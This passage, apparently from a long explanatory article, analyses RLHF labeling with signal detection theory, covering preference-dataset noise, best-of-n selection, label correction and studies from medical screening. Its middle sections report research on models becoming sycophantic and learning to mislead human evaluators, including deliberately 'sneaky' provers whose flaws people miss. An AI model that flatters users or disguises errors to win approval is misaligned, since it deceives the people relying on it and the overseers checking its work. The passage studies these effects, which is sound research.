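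But this can't explain why the models favored features that people disliked in the rewritten pairs. One likely reason is that style and substance are correlated in ordinary data. Knowledgeable answers may use more technical terms, so labelers who choose them for their content can still teach the reward model to favor jargon. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which uses the same collection, likewise describes surface cues that predict labelers' choices. In that case the labels may be correct, and the error arises when the reward model relies on a cue that no longer indicates quality.

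The study can't show how much of the problem comes from labelers' own bias and how much from such cues. The people who judged the rewritten pairs were not the original labelers, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature may have made it more noticeable. Asking the original labelers to judge the rewritten pairs would help. If they also preferred unnecessary jargon, the reward model would have learned their bias. If they rejected it, the model would have wrongly learned to favor jargon from sound judgments.

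### How noisy are real preference datasets?

Pan and colleagues also estimated the share of wrong labels in five well-known datasets. They used Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Estimated share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
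| SHP | People | 47.8% |

These figures are poor estimates of how often labelers err. Cleanlab flags labels that may be wrong, and nobody rechecked them by hand for this comparison. A label can look wrong because the labeler had unusual taste or because the model is bad at predicting preferences. When Cleanlab flags nearly half the labels in a dataset of two-way choices, the model's predictions may be little better than guesses.

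The high figures may also reflect the format of the data. Pan and colleagues score each answer separately instead of comparing pairs. If they treated every rejected answer as bad, a good answer that lost to a better one would look like a labeling error. HH-RLHF and SHP consist of comparisons, whereas the three datasets with low estimates also contain ratings of single answers.

A low estimate doesn't prove that the labels are good either, because a consistent bias looks like a valid pattern. In the two-style example, labelers approve 79% of confident answers and flag the other 21%, so a program that used only the style would mark those flags as suspicious. But 94% of the flagged answers are flawed, so removing the suspicious labels would delete mostly correct flags and strengthen the bias. A program that also assessed the content would do better, but Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their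 filter may fail when errors resemble genuine patterns.

### When the labeler's state changes

Labelers' criteria also move during a session, which harms the reward model if the kind of output they see depends on the time. If they see all kinds of output in random order, the approval formula still holds with H and FA averaged over the session, so the drift only rescales the reward. But if they always judge long code changes in the last hour, the reward model learns that hour's criterion as a bonus or penalty for long code changes.

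Random order doesn't help if fatigue or distress changes which answers labelers prefer. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that labelers under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If a share f of the labels comes from people in that state, and the state raises their chance of choosing such an answer by δ, the overall chance rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, a 50% chance becomes 53%, and the Bradley–Terry reward difference grows by about 0.12.

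Hiring more labelers under the same conditions does not change this shift. It may not make the estimates much more precise either, because people who share an employer and a workload may make similar errors. For example, if 1,000 labelers work in groups of 200 and their errors have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their estimates are about as precise as those of 48 independent labelers.

The proposal has no data from labelers. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, and the values of f, δ and the correlation are invented. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that labelers' preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing material. Only companies with records of individual labelers could test that prediction.

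A proposed public audit would give models 200 prompts, some neutral and some about grief or loneliness, and measure how quickly and strongly the answers validate the user's feelings. A planned pilot would compare three versions of one model from successive stages of training. Even a clear difference between versions wouldn't establish its cause, since the developer might have wanted a warmer model. A controlled experiment could randomly assign labelers to distressing or neutral material, then give both groups the same comparisons.

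They also point out that ordinary tests of reward models would miss such a bias. Developers usually check a reward model against labels held back from training, which come from the same labelers. In the comparison of plain and confident answers, a reward model that always favored confidence would match 62% of the held-back labels, while one that always favored the less flawed style would match 38%.

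## What happens when a model is trained on its labelers' approval?

When a developer trains a model to earn high scores from a reward model, the flaws that remain in the trained model's outputs are increasingly the ones that labelers miss. This happens even if the reward model has learned the labelers' judgments perfectly and the labelers work exactly as before.

### Showing the least suspicious draft

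The simplest way to use a reward is to have the model write several drafts and show only the one with the highest score. Suppose the reward model gives the highest score to the draft with the least evidence of a flaw, and that this evidence is fixed for each draft, so a labeler would find the same amount on every reading. Suppose also that the labeler has a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0, and therefore misses 16% of flawed drafts when they haven't been selected this way.

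Now take a question so hard that every draft is flawed. The labeler flags the least suspicious draft only if they would have flagged all the others too, so with n drafts the chance of a miss is 1 − .84ⁿ:

| Flawed drafts to choose from | Chance that the labeler misses the flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 75% |
| 16 | 94% |

With four drafts, the labeler's miss rate rises from 16% to 50%, although the labeler has not changed. The rise is smaller if some of the noise comes from the labeler's state, which the reward model can't predict. If half the variance came from that state, the miss rate would be about 37%.

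On most questions, some drafts are flawed and others are sound. If 20% are flawed, choosing the least suspicious of four has these effects:

| | One draft | Least suspicious of four |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are flawed | 20% | 1.7% |
| Outputs that the labeler flags | 29.5% | 0.8% |
| Share of flaws that the labeler misses | 16% | 86% |
| Outputs with a missed flaw | 3.2% | 1.5% |

Selection here makes flawed outputs about twelve times rarer. But the labeler misses most of the remaining flaws, so the number of missed flaws only halves. A developer who counted flags would see a 97% drop.

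Testing the labeler on gold items from an older model would not reveal the problem. The labeler still catches 84% of the flaws in those items, because nobody selected them for looking sound. That figure is accurate, but it covers flaws that the new model has mostly stopped making. On the new model's outputs, the same labeler catches 50% of flaws on the hard question and 14% in the mixed case.

Testing the labeler on fresh gold items from the new model would reveal the lower hit rate, but interpreting it requires the false-alarm rate. If selection affects only flawed outputs, the labeler still flags 16% of sound ones, and a hit rate of 50% gives a d′ of 1.0 and a c of 0.5. If the model also shows the least suspicious of four sound drafts, false alarms fall to 0.06%, and the same hit rate gives a d′ of 3.2 and a c of 1.6, although the labeler's threshold is the same in both cases.

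### Which behaviors become more common

Reinforcement learning makes some outputs more probable and others less, instead of picking from finished drafts. Shapira and colleagues analyze an idealized version in their theorem on sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. The developer maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. If training reaches the exact optimum, the probability of an answer y becomes

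π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(βr(y))/Z

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, r(y) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures the strength of optimization and grows as the penalty weakens.

Under this formula, if the reward falls in a straight line as the evidence of a flaw rises, both bell curves move toward less evidence by the same distance and keep their widths. After a move of one standard deviation, labeler A catches 50% of flaws and flags 2% of sound outputs. Those are labeler B's rates, so A would appear on a gold test to have become reluctant to flag, although A's threshold hasn't moved.

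For any behavior, let g be 1 for answers that show it and 0 for the rest. Training then changes the share of answers that show the behavior by

Cov(g, e^(βr))/Z

with the covariance taken over the starting model's answers. Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when agreement with the false belief goes together with a high value of e^(βr). When optimization is weak, this reduces to a comparison of averages: sycophancy rises if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones.

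Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons that fit the Bradley–Terry formula, so the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that labelers choose the agreeing one. Suppose labelers choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time in every such pair. The gap is then 0.5, and all agreeing answers earn the same reward. A model that initially agreed in 20% of its answers would agree in 29% at β = 1 and in 65% at β = 4, so a mild preference among labelers can become the model's usual behavior. A model that never endorsed the false belief would not start to, because the training formula only reweights answers the model already gives.

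Strong optimization can also turn a fall in agreement into a rise. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the other 10% have a reward of 3. Correcting answers have a higher average reward, so at β = 0.1 agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19.8%. At β = 1 it rises to 31%, because stronger optimization gives much more weight to the few agreeing answers with a reward of 3.

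To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

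That result supports the account of optimization, but it is close to what the mathematics guarantees, because the same kind of score both measured the gap and chose the answer. It does show that a gap measured on one model's instructed answers can predict what happens with another model's ordinary answers. The researchers did not examine the labels behind those reward models, so the result doesn't establish that labelers' bias caused the gaps. Real training also uses limited data and stops short of the exact optimum.

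Labelers might favor answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. A labeler who shares the mistake will see a correction as a flaw, so their sensitivity for that question is below zero. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worst when the person who asks the question also rates the answers, but they haven't tested this.

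### People's judgments before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report the best-known experiment on whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to catch. They trained two small models, Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long passages and DeepSeek-Coder 7B to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

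For question answering, the researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each item had a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For programming, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it and write tests. Both tasks used 250 questions, and nobody judged the same question twice.

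The models were trained on three different rewards. Two came from reward models for answering questions about passages. One of these was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The third reward was for programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

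In question answering, people earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Both kinds of error cost the same, and about half the answers were wrong, so the best criterion was close to 0. The programming task paid $9 for a correct judgment and $1 for a wrong one at full confidence, $4 and $2 at 75% confidence, and $2 either way for "unsure". People would earn the most by always claiming to be certain, so their ratings are a poor guide to how confident they were. Wen and colleagues warn against reading the ratings as probabilities.

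What Wen and colleagues call a false positive, an approved wrong answer, is a miss here. They calculated misses only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong:

| Task and reward | Misses before RLHF | Misses after | All wrong judgments before | All wrong judgments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
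| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models became barely more accurate, yet people approved their outputs more often, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points.

The paper's text doesn't give the false-alarm rate. A rough value follows from the overall error rate, which is an average of misses and false alarms weighted by how many outputs are wrong and right. If half the answers and 65% of the programs were wrong both before and after RLHF, which is roughly what the models' accuracy implies, the results are:

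| Task and reward | Estimated false alarms | Estimated d′ | Estimated c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 45% → 52% | 0.4 → −0.4 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 35% → 26% | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.6 |
| Programming | 34% → 42% | 0.9 → 0.3 | −0.1 → 0.1 |

Measured sensitivity fell in all three cases, and in one of them people did worse than chance. The criterion also rose, partly because the midpoint moved. A general shift toward approval would also make people more willing to approve correct answers, but that happened only with the Chatbot Arena reward.

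These estimates are rough, because the misses and the overall errors come from different sets of questions. They imply that approval rose by 8.5, 16.1 and 9.4 points, which does not match the measured increases very well. Estimates based on the changes in approval instead of the miss rates also show lower sensitivity in every case. ROC curves built from the confidence ratings for right and wrong outputs would give a better answer.

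Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. People used the full three minutes to judge answers from before and after RLHF. They spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% or 76% of the people who judged answers, depending on the reward, and for nine of the ten who judged programs.

Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were sometimes inconsistent or relied on irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read and more often passed the tests people wrote. One program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full test set.

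Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Misses rose much less than with the imperfect rewards, which suggests that the choice of reward caused most of the harm, rather than further training in general.

### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the training setup may account for much of this result. They started from the original code, intending to build on it, and reproduced the rise in reward and slight fall in accuracy. They then noticed that their trained models gave the same answer, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

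During training, the question-answering model was given only the opening of each passage. GPT-4o classified this shortened text as insufficient to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. In signal detection terms, the reward carried almost no evidence about whether an answer was wrong, so the model could gain more by becoming persuasive than by becoming correct.

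Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three experiments, which used the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1 8B, and had the model reason before it answered. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy then rose during training to more than 70%, compared with about 50% in the original experiment. They found no sign that the model was earning higher rewards at the expense of accuracy.

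They attribute the whole original pattern to the missing text, but their follow-up doesn't establish this. When they shortened the passages again and kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern did not return. Changing the model or prompts may therefore have been enough to remove it. In the programming experiment, they found that the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not rerun that experiment, but they would be surprised if these limits explained most of its effect.

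Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward models' information deliberately, because real labelers can't check a long passage for every answer either. The reply has some merit, since their own evaluators had three minutes for thousands of words. But those evaluators could at least search the passage, and the paper didn't mention that the reward models couldn't. It presented the training as a standard RLHF pipeline, and the criticism seems right on this point.

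Chandna and colleagues consider it clearly true in theory that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has happened in deployed systems that learned from users' feedback. They object that the experiment shows little about how often, or how strongly, it happens when developers train on paid labelers' judgments in the usual way.

They also did not repeat the study with people, so nobody knows how well people would catch the corrected model's errors. Higher accuracy doesn't settle this, since in the example with four drafts, flawed outputs became one-twelfth as common while the share of them that the labeler missed rose from 16% to 86%. The original measurements still show that people can lose much of their ability to judge a model's answers after the model is trained on a poor reward, but are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has an effect of that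 size.

### Other evidence that training changes the flaws

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar combination of higher approval and more misleading language. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, a rise of 48% over the starting model. The model's responses to political questions also contained more empty rhetoric and more weasel words (vague phrases that avoid a firm claim). Both language measures describe only the outputs, so they don't show whether evaluators missed the misleading language or noticed it and didn't mind.

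*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a stronger test of whether training can hide flaws. Researchers at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school math problems in two roles. They rewarded the model in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced a smaller model, the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. In each round, they retrained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

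Over the rounds, the flaws in the sneaky solutions became subtler, and people with limited time became less accurate at judging those solutions but more accurate at judging the helpful ones. Solutions that became more convincing to a small model also became more convincing to people, even though the reward didn't include any person's approval. This matters for RLHF, where a reward model also takes the place of the labelers. But the sneaky role deliberately rewarded wrong answers, so the experiment shows that training can produce flaws that people miss, not that ordinary training does.

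A shift of both bell curves toward less evidence would produce the pattern of more misses on incorrect solutions and fewer false alarms on correct ones. Such a shift raises c and can leave d′ unchanged, whereas Wen and colleagues found a loss of sensitivity. The difference makes sense because the verifier learned from known correct answers, while the question-answering reward models could not check answers against the passage.

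Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model by rewarding only correct answers. It solved more problems, but people under time pressure found its solutions hard to evaluate. Taking approval out of the reward can therefore remove the incentive to look right, but labelers may still be unable to check the outputs.

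## Can the labeling process be arranged so that fewer flaws are missed?

A common way to reduce labeling errors is to have several people judge each output and take the majority's answer. This works well when people make independent errors, but it can't correct a strict criterion that they all share.

A majority of three misses a flaw if at least two of them miss it. If each labeler misses it with probability m, independently of the others, the majority misses it with probability

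m³ + 3m²(1 − m)

This is smaller than m when m is below one half, equal to m at one half, and larger than m above it. The same formula applies to false alarms. The table shows what happens with groups of people like labeler A, labeler B, and someone with the same d′ of 2 but a criterion of 1.5:

| Labelers | Misses: one | Three | Seven | False alarms: one | Three | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
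| Like A (c = 0) | 16% | 7% | 1.5% | 16% | 7% | 1.5% |
| Like B (c = 1) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 2% | 0.1% | Almost none |
| Stricter (c = 1.5) | 69% | 77% | 86% | 0.6% | 0.01% | Almost none |

Three people like B have a higher d′ as a group, about 3.0. But the group's criterion rises to about 1.5, so the gain only reduces false alarms, which were already rare.

Labelers' errors also aren't independent, because some flawed outputs look fine to everyone. If half the variance in the evidence comes from the output itself, even an unlimited number of labelers like A would miss 8% of flaws.

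A low average miss rate can hide the problem too. Suppose one flaw in five is subtle, and labelers miss 70% of subtle flaws and 5% of obvious ones, for an average of 18%. A majority vote among seven labelers would catch nearly every obvious flaw but miss 87% of the subtle ones, so it would still miss 17% of all flaws.

The developer can instead treat an output as flawed if any one of three labelers flags it, rather than requiring a majority. Three independent labelers like B then catch 87.5% of flaws and flag 6% of sound outputs. The number of flags required acts as the group's criterion, and the developer can lower it without changing how any labeler works.

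### Labeling blood cells

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested several ways to reduce misses. They first reanalyzed experiments in which students judged whether white blood cells in pictures were cancerous. The students knew what share of the cells in each block of pictures was cancerous. When that share was 10%, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and majority votes by groups of three, five and seven missed even more. When the share was 90%, larger groups raised more false alarms. In nearly every other condition, larger groups made fewer errors of both kinds.

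They then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for prizes by labeling medical images. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. A third of the images people saw were gold items, which were used to give feedback and determine who won. They randomly split the 290 participants into four groups. In two groups, 20% of the gold items were cancerous, and in the other two, 50% were. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other gave a probability from 0 to 100%.

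People who saw balanced gold items missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images and raised more false alarms, so their two error rates were closer together. Expectations may not be the only reason, because prizes depended only on the gold items. When half of those items were cancerous, a looser criterion also improved people's chances of winning.

### Correcting the probabilities

Probabilities also allow a correction after the fact. Epping and colleagues used a method called linear-in-log-odds recalibration, which turns a stated probability p into a corrected one, f(p):

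ln[f(p)/(1 − f(p))] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

In *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) estimated α and β from the gold items. α corrects over- or underconfidence, and β corrects a general tendency to answer too high or too low. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, stated probabilities of 20% and 80% become 33% and 67%. If β is 1 instead, the stated 20% becomes 58%.

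If α is positive, the correction keeps each person's answers in the same order, so it changes which answers count as flags but can't raise that person's sensitivity. For example, if the developer flags everything above a corrected probability of 50%, then with α = 0.5 and β = 1, any stated probability above 12% becomes a flag.

The results for the groups with 20% cancerous gold items were:

| Labels | Misses | False alarms |
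|---|---|---|
| Individuals, yes/no or uncorrected probabilities | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| Individuals, corrected | 58% | About 3% |
| Nine people, yes/no | 28% | Below 3% |
| Nine people, each corrected, then averaged | About 55% | Below 3% |
| The same, with the average also corrected | About 9% | About 3% |

Correcting individuals' probabilities greatly increased their miss rate. Epping and colleagues suggest that individual corrections can be unstable and excessive when flaws are rare. But signal detection theory predicts roughly this result even from a perfect correction. The uncorrected error rates imply a d′ of about 1.5. At that sensitivity and a base rate of 20%, flagging anything more than 50% likely to be cancerous gives a criterion of about 0.9 and a miss rate of about 58%. The corrected probabilities may have been quite accurate, in which case the 50% cutoff was the problem.

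Averaging corrected probabilities creates a different problem, because the average doesn't combine the evidence behind them. Suppose three people with independent evidence each correctly calculate a 40% chance that a cell is cancerous, when the base rate is 20%. Each has found some evidence of cancer, so the chance given all their evidence is higher, at 83%. Their average is only 40%. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove that averaging different forecasts, each ideal given its own information, can't in general give the probability that follows from all of them together. In the blood-cell experiment, about 75% of the cells with an average probability between 29% and 43% were cancerous.

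Vote shares have a similar weakness. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) found that, in 39 sets of human labels, the share of votes for the winning answer tended to understate the chance that it was right. If each labeler is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the winning answer in a large crowd gets about 70% of the votes but is almost always right.

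This explains why the average needed its own correction, and perhaps why averages of individually corrected answers were the worst calibrated. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes how averaging can improve calibration when the individual forecasts are overconfident. Removing the overconfidence before averaging leaves the average too cautious.

The final correction raised many averages above 50%, which cut the misses to about 9%. With 3% false alarms, d′ is about 3.2 and the criterion is 0.3. But the developer could have produced the same flags by lowering the cutoff instead. The improvement over yes/no votes could also be mostly a change of criterion, since a crowd with 28% misses and 0.5% false alarms would have about the same d′.

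The correction reflects the proportion of gold items that are flawed. If half the gold items are flawed but only 20% of ordinary outputs are, the fitted β will be too high by ln 4 (about 1.4), and the analyst has to subtract this to get accurate probabilities.

Correcting each person's answers can still make a crowd more sensitive, because it reduces the influence of people whose answers are only weakly related to the truth. In the companion paper, 360 online workers judged cells, about half of which were cancerous. Correction barely changed their individual accuracy (65.3% before, 65.4% after), but the accuracy of the whole crowd's averaged answers rose from 81.6% to 85.1%. Misses fell from 20% to 5.5% and false alarms rose from 17% to 24%, so d′ rose from about 1.8 to 2.3 while the criterion fell by about half a unit. Six gold items per person, three of each kind, gave most of the benefit.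 Measuring one labeler's d′ takes far more items, but errors in the individual corrections partly cancel out across the crowd.

### What image classifiers inherit

Epping and colleagues also trained image classifiers on each set of crowd labels and tested them on images left out of training. Classifiers trained on the yes/no labels, which had a 28% miss rate, missed 24% of cancerous cells, so they reproduced most but not all of the crowd's reluctance to flag. Those trained on the fully corrected labels missed the fewest. Every classifier was less well calibrated than its labels, so its probabilities still need to be checked even when the labels have been corrected.

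A classifier can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on when some of the label errors are random, because it learns what cancerous cells have in common instead of memorizing each label. In the companion paper, labels based on five people per image were 73.5% accurate, and the classifiers trained on them were 81.1% accurate on new images.

Reward models should also benefit from this averaging, but they should still learn any criterion that all labelers share. A shared criterion does little harm to rankings or to choices between two outputs, so balanced gold items would help mainly when the developer applies a fixed cutoff to the model's scores, for example to decide which outputs a human should check.

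Other differences make the results harder to transfer. A single α and β can't remove labelers' leniency toward confident answers, because the correction treats a stated 30% the same way whatever the output's style. Specialists who could examine the cells provided the gold labels, whereas experts may disagree about what counts as a misleading answer. Training a model on a reward also changes which flaws remain, whereas blood cells don't change in response to the classifier. A correction fitted on the model's earlier outputs may therefore no longer suit its later ones.

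### Seeded flaws and catch trials

Balanced gold items are one way to make flaws seem more common, and adding seeded flaws to ordinary work is another. In a 2007 experiment, people searched 1,000 luggage images, 2% of which contained a target, and got no feedback. The researchers added ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and gave feedback during the bursts. Misses no longer rose when targets were rare, but false alarms increased and d′ stayed about the same. Later studies of baggage screeners and of specialists who look for cervical cancer found that such bursts also raised d′.

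It is unclear how long the effect lasts. Some experiments suggest that it fades within a few dozen images. But in the skin-lesion study, *How one block of trials influences the next*, a balanced block of 80 images with feedback lowered the criterion throughout the next block, even when people took a long break in between. The balanced block left d′ almost unchanged. Balanced blocks without feedback had no clear effect.

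Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, asked whether seeding images with targets is a better use of people's time than adding a second reader. They modeled their comparison on a screening service in Australia, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. In the alternative, one person viewed each image, and the time saved went to catch trials, which were extra images that always contained a target and were followed by feedback. The catch trials raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the catch trials, as radiologists would also have to know.

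When people looked for letters, the catch trials probably raised hits and lowered the criterion, but the evidence that they raised sensitivity was weak. The second experiment used blurred disks that looked more like tumors. Hits probably rose again, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial.

Two details complicate the comparison between catch trials and double screening. With catch trials, a flagged image counted as a detection if either of two reviewers agreed, whereas under double screening a disagreement went to a single reviewer. The catch-trial rule is more lenient, so it would raise both hits and false alarms even if the first viewer's criterion stayed the same. The workloads also had the same number of images but took different amounts of time. In the letter experiment, people took 22.8 seconds to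 decide that a target was absent with catch trials and 13.5 seconds with double screening.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In one of their experiments, people searched 150 displays for a T or an O, each present 10% of the time. Adding 50 displays with seeded targets raised the hit rate on the original displays from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no significant change in false alarms. Becker and colleagues attribute this to better sensitivity. But false alarms were so rare that the experiment could easily have missed a change in criterion. If the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.6%, less than one more false alarm per person, a lower criterion would explain the whole gain.

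Eye tracking supports their view better. Seeding targets made people look more at items that resembled those targets, but they did not inspect more items overall. The benefit was similarly narrow. When every seeded target was a T, people became no better at finding Os. A developer who seeds only wrong dates might likewise train labelers to check dates without making them better at catching faulty reasoning.

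Seeded flaws must also look real. Airports project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags to keep screeners alert and to measure their performance. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 such images. About 34% had visible errors, such as a weapon passing through another object, or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners at the airport studied detected 88% of the projected threats, but they may have caught some because the images looked fake. A seeded bug that doesn't match the style of the surrounding code could likewise inflate a labeler's hit rate.

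### Second readers

The best evidence on second readers comes from breast screening. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 examinations in the Netherlands. Two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the other's decision, and either could recall the woman for more tests. The table counts cancers found by screening or diagnosed within about two years:

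| | Cancers found, of 866 | False recalls | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 616 (71%) | 2,312 (2.4%) | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Either reader | 698 (81%) | 2,842 (2.9%) | 2.8 | 0.5 |

The second reader made the pair somewhat more sensitive and less strict. But these pairs still missed 19% of the cancers, while two equally good readers with independent errors would have missed only about 8%. Some tumors were probably invisible to both readers, or not yet there. Laboratory results are mixed. One study found that pairs did no better than their better member, while another, which Hadjipanayi and colleagues describe, found that two readers missed less.

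Second readers are more useful if they can't see the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the records of 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader recalled a woman for further tests at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% of the time if they couldn't. When the first reader passed the mammogram, seeing the decision made no difference. The screening centers had chosen their own procedures, so other differences between the centers may have contributed.

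### Comparing the costs

The methods differ in how much work they add and in what they change:

| Method | d′ | c | Extra judgments per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced gold items with feedback | Little change | Lower | 500 on DiagnosUs, or none if gold items are already in use |
| Seeded flaws | Mixed results, perhaps higher for the seeded kinds | Usually lower | 200–400 in the search experiments |
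| Blind second reader, either can flag | Somewhat higher | Lower | 1,000 |

In the Dutch program, the second reader found one additional cancer per 1,200 readings. The second reading was affordable because radiologists accounted for less than 10% of the €66 cost of each examination. Labelers' time is probably a much larger share of the cost of checking AI outputs.

Whether a second labeler is worth the money depends on how many errors the two labelers share. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, where misses were nine times as bad as false alarms, labeler B's errors did 468 units of harm and labeler A's did 288. Adding a second labeler like B would reduce B's total to 261 if their errors were independent, but only to about 330 if half the variance in their evidence were shared. Using balanced gold items to move B's criterion to 0 would reduce B's total to 288, the same as A's. The gold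 items, which cost less, could therefore reduce harm more than a second labeler would, but B would then produce 144 false alarms for someone to review, compared with about 35 from the pair.

Balanced gold items don't show how labelers perform in everyday work, so Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of gold items. They recommend using a balanced set to give labelers feedback and a set with the real base rate of flaws to measure how many flaws labelers miss.

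## Can labels and reward models be corrected afterwards?

A developer who already has a large set of labels may be able to correct them by calculation instead of collecting new ones. The simplest thing to correct is a flaw rate. If a share p of outputs is flawed, labelers flag a share H × p + FA × (1 − p) of them, and solving for p gives

true rate = (flagged rate − FA)/(H − FA)

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, can correct a labeler's flag rate. It subtracts the false-alarm rate (FA) from the flag rate, then divides by the hit rate (H) minus FA. When 10% of outputs are flawed, labeler A (H = .84, FA = .16) flags 22.8% of all outputs and labeler B (H = .50, FA = .02) flags 6.8%. The correction gives the true 10% for both, since (.228 − .16)/.68 = (.068 − .02)/.48 = .10.

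When flaws are rare, a small error in A's measured false-alarm rate causes a large error in the corrected estimate. If only 1% of outputs are flawed, A flags 16.7%, and nearly all of those flags are false alarms. A developer who thinks A's false-alarm rate is .15 instead of .16 will estimate that 2.4% of outputs are flawed, and one who thinks it is .17 will get −0.5%. To estimate a flaw rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, the developer would need about 44,000 sound gold items just to measure A's false-alarm rate. Experts could get an equally precise estimate without A by checking 1,500 random outputs.

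Researchers now use the estimator to correct AI judges, which are models that grade other models' outputs. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used it to correct GPT-4.1-mini's estimates of how often visitors to Chatbot Arena preferred each of six chatbots, and it removed most of the bias. They also worked out when it is better to use trusted labels to measure a judge's errors than to estimate the rate directly. Even with unlimited AI labels, correcting a judge that is equally accurate on flawed and sound outputs is better only if the judge is right more than 85% of the time. At 95% accuracy, it is better only if between 6% and 94% of outputs are flawed. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

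### Error rates that don't carry over

The estimator works even if the gold items have a different base rate from the ordinary outputs, as seeded or balanced sets do, but H and FA must be the same in both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to estimate how often reviewers' comments on scientific papers were similar. It measured the judge's error rates on a set built around AI reviews, then assumed that the same rates held for comments by two human reviewers. The paper calls this assumption plausible but untested.

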